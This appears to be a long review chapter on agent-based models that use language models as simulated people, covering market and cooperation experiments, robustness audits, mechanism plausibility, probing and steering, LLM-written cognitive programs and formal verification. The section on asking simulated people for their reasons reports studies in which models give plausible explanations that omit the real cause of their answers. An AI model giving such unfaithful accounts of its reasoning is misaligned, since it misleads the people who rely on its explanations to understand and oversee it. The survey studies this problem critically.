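In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the simulated people the same and changed the formal model around them. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The total gain is largest, at 260 − 140 = 120, when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. The simulated traders achieved 89% of the possible gain in this market, averaged over four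 language models. When the program instead paired them at random to bargain, they achieved 56%.

In the call market, the matching program largely determines the outcome, so we can learn little about the traders from a good result. Li and Tao warn that readers can easily credit the agents with an outcome that comes from the rules for who interacts with whom and when.

Changing the language model can also reverse the ranking of the rules. Chupilkin tested a continuous auction, in which traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or make their own. Traders run on Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81% of the possible gain by bargaining and 35% in the auction, while those run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33% by bargaining and 81% in the auction. The study had no human traders, so it can't show which ranking holds for people.

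### A realistic group with unrealistic members

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation with people who had played the same game. In the original experiment, 625 people on a grid and 604 on an irregular network played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 points and the cooperator gets nothing.

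The simulation kept the networks and payoffs, and a language model chose each player's action. The researchers labelled the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompt to make the famous game harder to recognise. They tried nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates. They continued with Llama 4 because it came closest to the human results, so part of the agreement is due to selection.

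As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and was similar on both networks. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the last two rows, players' neighbours changed every round.

| Network | People | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
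| Irregular | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The simulated players' averages were off by 4 to 9 points, so the group matched the shape of the human curve better than its level. In three of the four cases, they differed from one another less than half as much as people did.

The researchers also tried a very simple rule, in which every player tosses a coin weighted to the human average. The coins reproduced the distribution of individual behaviour better than the language model did on the irregular network with fixed neighbours and on the grid with changing ones. On the irregular network with changing neighbours, the language model did better. (The coins did have the advantage of knowing the human average.)

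The simulated players also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's probability of cooperating rose roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. The simulated players often reacted more strongly. On the fixed grid, simulated players who had just defected reacted in the opposite direction from people. For those who had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with random ones reduced that error to about 26 points but did not correct the pattern.

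### How errors cancel and then return

A group can behave realistically although its members do not, because different errors can offset each other. Suppose each member of a large group cooperates with probability a + b·x, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Cooperation settles at the level where x = a + b·x, which gives

x = a / (1 − b)

Suppose real people have a = 0.20 and b = 0.5, and simulated people have a = 0.08 and b = 0.8. The simulated people are less willing to cooperate on their own and copy their neighbours more, but cooperation settles at 40% in both groups. Now a campaign raises everyone's a by 0.05. Cooperation rises to 0.25 / 0.5 = 50% among real people and to 0.13 / 0.2 = 65% among simulated people. The simulation matched the real cooperation rate exactly before the campaign, but it predicts a rise of 25 percentage points when the real rise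 is 10, which overstates the effect by a factor of 2.5.

Errors can also cancel between people, as in the simulated crowd that had the right average threshold but never started to protest.

In a combined model, an error in the simulated people can produce an opposite error in the equations. Suppose each case of a disease would infect three others if everybody went out, but only half the population does, so each case infects 1.5. A modeller's simulated public is too careless, and 75% of it goes out. When the modeller fits the contagiousness of the virus to the recorded cases, he gets 2 instead of 3, and the model fits the data perfectly because 2 × 0.75 is also 1.5. A government order then reduces the share going out to 40%, both in reality and in the model. Each real case infects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing, but in the model each case infects 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the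 epidemic dies out.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that group-level agreement may be good enough for forecasts under conditions close to those already tested, but they consider it insufficient for understanding how people will respond to an intervention.

### What researchers have checked

Few simulations have been tested that thoroughly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Twelve used comparison with human data as a main test, and four more used it as supporting evidence. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable or resembled a well-known social pattern, and in some studies a language model made the judgement. The Dewberry Hollow epidemic is one of the fifteen.

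Most of the studies relied on a single run, according to the reviewers, and none did the sensitivity analysis needed to identify which assumptions matter. (Williams and colleagues, with ten runs per condition, were better than most on the first count.)

Even researchers who compare a simulation with data may test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of social networks simulated to study the effects of a platform's design or algorithms. Researchers usually check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, but the simulation's result depends on who reacts to whom, and when. Larooij and Törnberg think that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, though they see some promise in using them to study things that simple rules leave out, such as the role of stories in society.

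*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* proposes that researchers systematically vary a simulation's design and claim only the results that hold across the variations. Its first demonstration is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of GPT-5.2, with 30 runs per condition. Both copies have the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. Writing this persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, so the players went from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting.

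The same change produced a gap of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek v3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have missed the problem. Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms generally raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented the history of play had little effect.

The second demonstration is a social network of 100 agents who post about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. When the agents started with slightly more like-minded contacts, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%, which reversed the conclusion about whether most interactions stay within one side. The researchers don't count this as a fault, because real networks differ in the same way and the conclusion may hold for some but not others. A bulleted list, by contrast, has no counterpart in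 the world being simulated.

### How defenders respond

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* accepts the objection that every empirical method, including surveys and ordinary agent-based models, is sensitive to the researcher's choices, but points out that those fields have developed routine checks for this. Some would use simulations only to suggest hypotheses, but the paper responds that researchers are already testing public health measures and platform policies on them, and argues that claims based on such tests need the strictest audits.

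The dissertation *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* defends the method for qualitative claims but concedes that it is weakest for the quantitative ones that modellers most often want. This is a fair reading of the epidemic results, but it leaves the method with a modest role, because few people doubted that residents stay at home more when cases rise. Even the direction of an effect is not always reliable, as the savings sentence and Chupilkin's two markets show.

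Rajan and Ruaño take the pragmatic view that simulated people are useful if they pass a benchmark and the conclusions hold when the model changes. Their own conclusions held when a logistic rule replaced the language model. This makes the conclusions more credible, but it also means they did not require a language model.

The most practical objection is that these simulations are expensive and slow. Testing five wordings of the Dewberry Hollow prompt on four language models, with 30 runs of each combination, would take 600 runs and three million decisions. That would cost $1,200 at the 2023 price and take about 50 days if the runs were done one at a time. Fitting a response curve first, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* did, would take 462 decisions for each of the 20 combinations, or 9,240 decisions, and cost less than $4. The modeller could then run the epidemic model on the fitted curves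 as often as they like. This shortcut works when a decision depends on a few numbers that the modeller can list in advance, such as symptoms and case counts, but it is much harder to apply when the simulated people read each other's posts.

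## Whether the combined model can still be understood

The short equation that stood in for Dewberry Hollow's residents took less computation than the language model, and anyone could read it. With the language model in its place, it is less clear what it would mean to understand the simulation. In the simulated bank run, for example, a depositor sees an index of the bank's risk and a few posts, then withdraws or stays. A bank supervisor may want to know what passed between the depositors and the banks, why a depositor withdrew, and whether real depositors withdraw for that reason.

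### What a clean interface shows

The supervisor can see what passes between the parts if the language model affects the rest of the simulation only through outputs that the program records. The record might show that a depositor saw a risk index of 0.4 and two worried posts and replied "withdraw", and that the bank then sold assets at a loss to pay. This is enough for a good deal of analysis. Rajan and Ruaño traced the panic from one bank to another by switching connections off, without needing to know how GPT-4.1 mini works internally.

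The record does not show whether the depositor reacted to the index or to the posts. The supervisor can test this by making the same call many times with and without the posts. If the depositor withdraws in 60% of calls with the posts and 20% without, the posts raise the withdrawal rate by 40 percentage points in that situation, but it is still unclear how. GPT-4.1 mini may have taken the posts as news about the bank, or associated them with articles about the real bank runs of March 2023. Both explanations fit the 40-point difference, but they predict different results for a bank that never made the news. The supervisor still would not know how the posts would affect real depositors, because the test involved only simulated ones.

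### Reproducing a pattern and explaining it

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, approach this problem using an idea from the philosophy of science, that of a mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon. A simulation that reproduces the phenomenon shows one way it could arise, but there may be many others. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply, although most people don't multiply that way. Studying the sticks wouldn't help a teacher predict which mistakes her pupils will make.

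The difference matters most for interventions. A barometer's needle predicts rain but doesn't cause it, so pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Anyone who uses a simulation to predict the effects of a new policy assumes that the parts the policy changes work as they do in reality. Zhao and colleagues therefore hold that a model without a plausible mechanism cannot test such a policy, however well it reproduces the past.

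Their Mechanism Plausibility Scale (unrelated to the levels of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework) sorts simulations by what the modeller has committed to. Their running example is a social network of language-model users:

| Level | What the modeller adds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A simulation | Users post, reply and share, and the researchers watch |
| 1 | A defined target | The simulation produces polarisation, measured by how users' sentiments cluster |
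| 2 | A hypothesis that links parts of the simulation to real causes | The feed polarises people by promoting posts that get many reactions |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Users' opinions come from survey data, and weakening the feed's promotion reduces polarisation |

Each level includes everything above it in the table and adds more claims that could turn out to be false. A simulation can be useful at any level. Schelling's housing model, for example, is only at Level 2, because its thresholds don't come from data.

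Level 2 is the awkward step when the people are simulated. The modeller has to claim that a language model's next-token prediction stands in for a user's decision, which assumes that the training data captured how such users behave. Zhao and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when that assumption is reasonable. They also found studies in which researchers tested the individual agents and treated the result as evidence about the whole simulation. In one study, researchers showed that their agents could write a user's posts with the right emotions and attitudes, and took this as support for their account of how opinions spread.

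The scale is hard to apply. Two reviewers independently rated 15 published simulations, and their weighted kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.21. After the researchers clarified the guidelines, it reached 0.50 for the agents but only 0.26 for the whole simulation. The reviewers eventually put nine of the 15 at Level 3, including Dewberry Hollow, which Larooij and Törnberg had listed among the studies that relied entirely on subjective checks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of evidence was too broad, so a Level 3 rating means only that a modeller has offered some evidence, whatever its quality.

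### When prediction is enough

Zhao and colleagues accept that prediction without understanding the model may be enough when people can compare its output with what happened. For example, a transport agency that used simulated commuters to forecast tomorrow's traffic would learn of its errors within a day. Zhao and colleagues also accept untested simulations for brainstorming. In a year-long project they describe, a university's emergency planners were sceptical of a simulation's predictions but found its mistakes useful, because they reminded the planners of things they knew but had not listed, such as wheelchair ramps.

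Their position seems too strict for new interventions. GPT-4 predicted the relative effects of unpublished survey experiments quite well, although nobody had identified a mechanism in it. A modeller can also check a simulation by testing a random sample of the possible interventions on people. The argument is strongest when no such test is possible, as with a city's first order to close every school. The modeller must then rely mostly on the mechanism, and even a plausible mechanism may give an effect of the wrong size.

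### Asking simulated people for their reasons

Researchers can ask a simulated person why it acted. The Dewberry Hollow program prompted GPT-3.5 to explain every decision, and many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a chain of thought can be persuasive without being faithful, which leads readers to trust the model more than they should.

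Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that models often change their answers when somebody reorders the options or slips a hint into the prompt, then give a logical-sounding argument that omits the real cause. Models also sometimes correct a mistake without correcting the written steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the same tendency to omit influential features of the prompt.

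It also happens when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The researchers count this explanation as missing a cause.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, although models may also keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning. These findings are discouraging for simulated people, since many of their decisions are easy. A model can decide whether someone with a cough stays at home without working through any steps, so its decision probably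 doesn't depend on the reasons it writes.

*Position* (2026) describes a better check, which is to change the factors given as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether its answer changes accordingly. This is particularly easy in a formal model because the modeller controls the inputs. If a resident stays at home "because of my cough", the modeller can remove the cough and repeat the call 100 times. If she goes out no more often than before, her explanation was wrong. *Position* also suggests training models on this test to make their explanations more faithful.

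Even a faithful reason would explain only the language model, not the people it simulates. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* illustrates the difference with a car and a pair of feet, which both get people from place to place but work quite differently.

### Looking inside the language model

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of the model's written reasons. The model processes text in 80 layers, each of which produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers used two methods to read and change the hidden state at layers 48 and 50.

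A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h:

score = w · h + b

To build one for risk-taking, the researchers recorded hidden states while the model chose between a gamble and a safe option. They then fitted the weights w and the constant b that best separated the trials in which it gambled from the others. On new trials of the economic games, the probe classified 82% correctly. To steer the model, they added a multiple λ of the probe's direction ŵ to the hidden state and let the remaining layers finish the job:

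h′ = h + λŵ

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that the researcher has not defined in advance. It is a small neural network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the original. Here the list has 65,536 numbers, nearly all zero. Because so few are nonzero at once, each number tends to correspond to one recognisable feature of the text, which another language model labels. To steer, the researchers raised the number for a chosen feature and converted the list back into a hidden state.

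In the lottery, 40 simulated people chose between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize. Someone who doesn't mind risk would switch to the gamble once the prize exceeds 100 tokens.

| Intervention | Prize at which they switched to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Persona "barely risky" | about 125 |
| Persona "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Two risk features raised moderately | from about 75 |
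| Two risk features raised more | 65–70 |
| Probe | any target from 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

The probe changed risk attitudes gradually, whereas the personas changed them abruptly. Gradual control could help with homogenisation. A modeller who had measured the risk attitudes of real people could give each simulated person a different probe setting, instead of relying on adjectives to produce the right spread.

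The advantage shrank when Fan and colleagues improved the prompts with six worked examples, an instruction to reason first, or both. These prompts still failed in the lottery. The examples left the switching point at about 100 tokens no matter how many of them showed someone taking the gamble, and reasoning first raised it to about 140. But in the ultimatum game, examples with reasoning moved the lowest acceptable offer gradually from about 10 to 40 tokens out of 100, while the probe covered 30 to 60.

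Prompts worked better than raising features on the creative tasks, in which the model listed uses for a brick or improvements to a stapler and five other language models scored the results. For the brick, raising creativity features lowered the average score by 0.23 points, while an instruction to reason first raised it by 1.52. For the stapler, the features added 0.45 points and the best prompt added 0.59. A single adjective is evidently a weak prompt to compare features against. Examples can show the model a degree of generosity that an adjective can't express, and a creative answer requires several changes at once, which are hard to produce by pushing the model in one direction.

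The probe shifted creativity scores from 4.0 when the target was 3 to 8.2 when it was 9. But GPT-5 gave both these scores and the ones used to train the probe, so the probe may have partly learned what GPT-5 rates as creative.

Raising the risk features changed the model's choice in the lottery, but this does not show that those features normally produce the choice. They were not among the ten most active features when the model played without interference. One of those ten concerned explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, which is hard to connect with a lottery.

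The probes' labels are doubtful too. The lottery probe was trained on trials in which the same unsteered model was offered different prizes, so the model will have gambled mostly when the prize was large. The probe may have found the direction for "this prize is large" instead of "this person likes risk". Adding either direction would make the model gamble sooner, so steering can't show which one the probe found. In the ultimatum game, the researchers labelled accepted offers as altruistic, but a purely selfish player would accept every offer. Since no people took part, the study could not show that the model's reasons match human ones.

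### Having the language model write the rule

A language model can also help without taking part in the simulation. It writes a program that describes how a person behaves, and researchers fit the program to human data and read it. Only the program goes into the formal model. To find a good program, a computer scores many candidates on recorded choices and returns the better ones to the language model to edit further. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used this method on learning tasks in three species, and their programs beat the best existing cognitive models for each.

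Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, also compared such programs with neural networks. They used five datasets in which people, monkeys, rats or flies repeatedly chose between options and received rewards. The best-fitting programs gave the actual choices a typical probability 4.1 percentage points higher than hand-written models did. The programs and the neural networks differed by only 0.05 points on average, though the networks were 0.9 points ahead on the human data.

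The programs for people contained an unexpected learning rule, in which people replace an option's old estimated value with its latest payout. The usual rule moves the value only part of the way towards each payout. In the discovered rule, the values of the other options also drift towards the recent average reward. This implies that a good reward on the last turn encourages people to repeat their choice, but good rewards before that encourage them to switch. Because the code was readable, Kasenberg and colleagues could test this prediction against the human data, which showed exactly this pattern.

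*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. In the study, 411 people played 300 rounds against bots with predictable habits. The best program for people predicted their moves about as well as a neural network. For people and for each language model, the researchers then looked at the simplest program that was almost as accurate as the best one. The program for people counts how often the opponent has made each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a table of how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table. Both models also won more often than people did. A modeller who compared the programs could see that these language models would make unrealistically observant opponents.

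Such programs can also describe one person instead of an average. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many programs that might explain a person's observed moves around a grid. Each program gives its predicted move a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible moves and an ε of 0.1, the move the person actually makes has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't. If two programs start out equally likely and differ on a single move, the one that predicted it correctly becomes 45 times as likely as the other.

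The method predicted people's next moves about as accurately as human observers did, and better than a neural network trained to imitate the moves or a language model that predicted them directly. The test suited the method well because the ten participants were acting out simple scripts, such as patrolling the grid. Even so, human observers were better at predicting some scripts, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

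Language models may write these rules at least as well as human programmers. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), two annotators and a language model wrote programs to describe the behaviour of pairs of people who had to coordinate. For consistency with that behaviour, the annotators' programs scored 0.35 in one block of the experiment and 0.56 in the other, while the model's scored 0.40 and 0.68. However, the model had the annotators' programs as examples, and its scores come only from its best-fitting programs.

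### Auditing the programs

A program can fit the data very well by reading the choice it is supposed to predict. This doesn't work in a simulation, where the choice doesn't exist until the program makes it. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a search that automatically rejects programs that use this choice, look at later trials or contain random steps.

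They tested the checks on a planning task, using a score that combines prediction error with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. The hand-written starting model scored 258. With the validity check and a second check for redundant parameters, the search reached 221. With neither check, it averaged 158, but the results varied widely and up to 18% of the accepted programs broke a rule. From a different starting point, removing both checks made almost no difference. An earlier method without these checks produced a valid final program in only three of five runs on each of three tasks.

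Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the fitted parameters correlated with traits measured outside the task. In the programs that passed the audit, the weight on planning ahead was lower for older people and higher for people with a higher IQ, in line with earlier research. The correlations were weak (about 0.2 or less in size), but they provide evidence about people that a good fit alone would not.

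A program that passes an audit is still a hypothesis, because different programs can fit the same choices. The next step is to run a new experiment that would tell them apart, and software can now do this too. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, describe a system that writes competing theories as programs, designs experiments to separate them, recruits people online and revises the theories. Its theories outperformed the established ones it started from and held up on other studies in two experimental settings.

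### Does accuracy cost readability?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. For simple repeated choices, the new programs come close. But the most accurate programs are code without being readable. The ones that matched the neural networks in Kasenberg's study were long and repetitive, and about 13 times as complex as the hand-written models, by a measure that counts operations and variables. The researchers therefore had the language model simplify them, while requiring each program to keep a set share of the gain in accuracy over the hand-written model:

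| Gain kept, at least | Complexity, compared with the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | readily understandable |

There is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but a modeller could keep three quarters of the gain in accuracy with a seventh of the complexity. The simplest programs were shorter on average than the hand-written models, and nearly all the discovered programs were more accurate than those models. Psychologists could evidently have made their models more accurate without making them less readable.

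Neural networks can also be made small enough to study. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often beat classical cognitive models.

All these results come from narrow tasks with a few possible actions and thousands of recorded choices. Each program covers one task, whereas Centaur covers 160. The programs also take numbers or other coded observations as input, so they cannot read text as a language model can. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) emphasises this advantage of language models.

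### Letting the language model read and a rule decide

A modeller can keep that ability by having the language model turn text into a few numbers and leaving the decision to an explicit rule. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, tried this in a simulated care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Equations determine how lonely the residents are. Once a week, the management uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to read a description of each very lonely resident and rate from 0 to 1 how urgently that person needs social events and home visits.

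Fixed formulas then set the policy. If the average priority for visits is above 0.75, for example, the probability that an eligible resident gets a visit rises by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.5. The loneliness threshold for eligibility falls by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.4. An auditor can trace every policy change to a number and a rule.

Average loneliness at the end was 0.607 with the formulas, 0.687 when the language model set the policy directly, and 0.674 with a policy that never changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that transparency need not reduce performance, but their evidence is thin. They ran each version only four times, and in every run the formulas raised visits to the highest level allowed. Visits had no cost in the simulation, so a fixed policy that started at that level would probably have done at least as well. The audit trail also ends at the language model, because the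 formulas show what follows from a priority of 0.8 but not why Llama chose 0.8.

The design may be more useful for simulated people than for their managers. In Pant's epidemic equation, the public responds only to deaths. A language model could read the mayor's latest announcement and rate how alarming it is, from 0 to 1, and the equation could include that rating a:

β(t) = β₀ · exp(−ζ · δI(t) − κ · a(t))

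With κ at 0.5, the most alarming announcement would cut transmission by 39%. The modeller would still have to estimate κ from what real people did after past announcements. But anyone could see how much the announcement matters in the model. The modeller could also check the language model's part separately by asking a few hundred people how alarming they found the same text.

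## What can be proved about a model that contains simulated people

A readable rule is also easier to prove things about. If an equation sets how far an alarming announcement cuts transmission, a verifier can prove that infections stay below some limit for every alarm rating from 0 to 1. If a language model determines the cut directly, the verifier has to analyze billions of numerical weights instead.

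For example, a model might contain a small bank that has 100 depositors with equal deposits and enough cash to pay 30 of them. More cash arrives the next morning. The property to prove is that the bank can pay everyone who asks before then, which depends on what the simulated depositors do.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantee (a separate scale from their levels of world model). Ad hoc testing is Level 1, and automated searches for failures are Levels 4 and 5. At Level 8, the verifier reports how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. At Level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero for a proof. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check. They consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

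### Proof through the network

The most direct proof would treat the language model as a mathematical function and work out everything it can do. Researchers already do this for much smaller neural networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task like this:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the property that the output must have. A proof has to cover every input in X, which usually contains far too many to test one by one.

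The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The wider range is sound, because it always contains the true value, but it is twice as wide as necessary because the method doesn't track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

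A tighter method, CROWN, writes the bounds on each output as linear functions of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in this example. Real networks are not linear, however. Many use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit's input could have either sign, CROWN encloses the unit's bent graph between two straight lines, which loosens the bounds. If the bounds become too loose to settle the question, the verifier uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into one case where the unit's input is positive and another where it is negative. Fifty undecided units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, and in the worst case a verifier that always reaches an answer needs exponential time.

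Loose bounds get worse as a network gets deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with simple ranges. This barely changed the results for a two-layer network, but it moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Fan's group steered, has 80 layers.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN combines CROWN with branch and bound. Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million.

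Language models are also harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size because they are transformers, which contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simpler networks. The competition's transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut them down to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The task is to prove that a classifier's output stays the same when each colour value in an image changes by at most 1/255. The two classifiers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

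Another benchmark, safeNLP, does deal with language, but its proofs cover only a small network that runs after the language model. The language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and the small network, with about 4,000 parameters, classifies the list. One task is to recognise when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers rephrase a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover a new paraphrase whose list falls outside the box. Work on language models themselves has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a step towards bounding the outputs of large GPT models.

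A verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input, whatever the size of the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore concludes that proof is practical only when the set of inputs has a structure that the verifier can exploit.

A formal model that contains simulated people can sometimes be verified, because a template writes their prompts and can limit how many are possible. Suppose a simulated depositor sees only the bank's risk index, rounded to one of 11 values, and the number of withdrawals so far, from 0 to 100. There are then 1,111 possible prompts. If the language model's weights are public and its reply is a single word, the modeller can calculate the probability of "withdraw" for each prompt. An ordinary verifier can then analyse the bank using a table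 of these probabilities in place of the language model. This method stops working if depositors read each other's posts, because almost any text can then appear in a prompt.

Even a successful proof about the network might establish only that a simulated depositor never withdraws while the risk index is below 0.2. Real depositors could still withdraw. It is also hard to decide what to prove about a simulated person, since nobody has a formal definition of realistic behaviour. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of its learned parts. For example, "the bank can pay everyone who asks" is easy to write formally without describing how depositors think.

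### A set of behaviours in place of the language model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a nondeterministic submodel instead: a list of possible behaviours without probabilities, all of which the proof must cover.

If the list allows any depositor to withdraw at any time, the verifier reports that the bank is unsafe and gives a counterexample in which 31 people withdraw. If the modeller instead assumes that at most 25 will withdraw before the new cash arrives, the bank is safe because it can pay 30. This one-line proof covers every group of up to 25 depositors, of which there are more than 10²³, and every order in which they might turn up.

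The proof depends entirely on the number 25, so it would be the same whichever company's language model played the depositors and however the modeller worded the prompt. That number is a claim about people and needs evidence.

Silicon Valley Bank lost about 24% of its deposits on the day before it closed, so a limit of 25% would have barely held that day. Supporting such a limit would take a very long record. If 30 comparable scares had each led to 25 withdrawals or fewer, we could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of the next one exceeding 25 is below about 10%, assuming it resembles the others. A simulation in which no more than 25 people ever withdrew would be even weaker evidence, because simulated people rarely make unusual choices.

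The modeller can sometimes replace an assumption about people with a rule that limits what they can do. In Rajan and Ruaño's bank-run simulation, a bank processes withdrawals of at most 10% of its original deposits per round. With that limit, cash for 30 depositors lasts three rounds even if all 100 try to withdraw at once. If new cash arrives within three rounds, the bank can pay every withdrawal it processes, however its depositors behave. The modeller still needs evidence that the limit will hold and the cash will arrive. The result is also weaker, because 70 people may still be waiting for their money.

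Translating a set of behaviours into formal language can also introduce errors. A modeller might ask a language model to translate an economist's description of how depositors behave. If the translation is wrong, the bank may learn nothing from a proof based on it, even if the proof is valid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of AI agents. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

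### False alarms

Broad sets of behaviour have worked well in older uses of verification, such as checking the software that connects a computer to its printer, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that they will work for people. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to list everything that matters, and a set broad enough to be safe would produce too many false alarms to be useful. If the set allows drivers to do anything, one of them might swerve into any car, so no car could pass verification. The bank's verifier would raise a similar false alarm if its counterexample were 31 people who all happened to close their accounts on the same ordinary day.

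A narrower set gives fewer false alarms, but real people are more likely to do something outside it. Seshia's group suggests looking for the weakest assumption the proof needs, then checking it while the system runs. For the bank, the weakest assumption is that at most 30 people withdraw, not 25. A program could count withdrawals and raise the alarm at 20, which would leave room for ten more while the bank arranged a loan. This helps only if the warning comes early enough, and in a panic withdrawals could go from 15 to 40 before the bank had time to respond. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on AI agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

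A modeller can also use probabilities to rule out far-fetched cases, even without knowing the exact probabilities. Seshia and colleagues mention convex Markov decision processes, models in which the probability of each change of state can lie anywhere in a stated set. Suppose there is good evidence that each of 100 depositors has at most a 20% chance of withdrawing today. If they decide independently, the chance that more than 30 of them withdraw is at most 0.6%.

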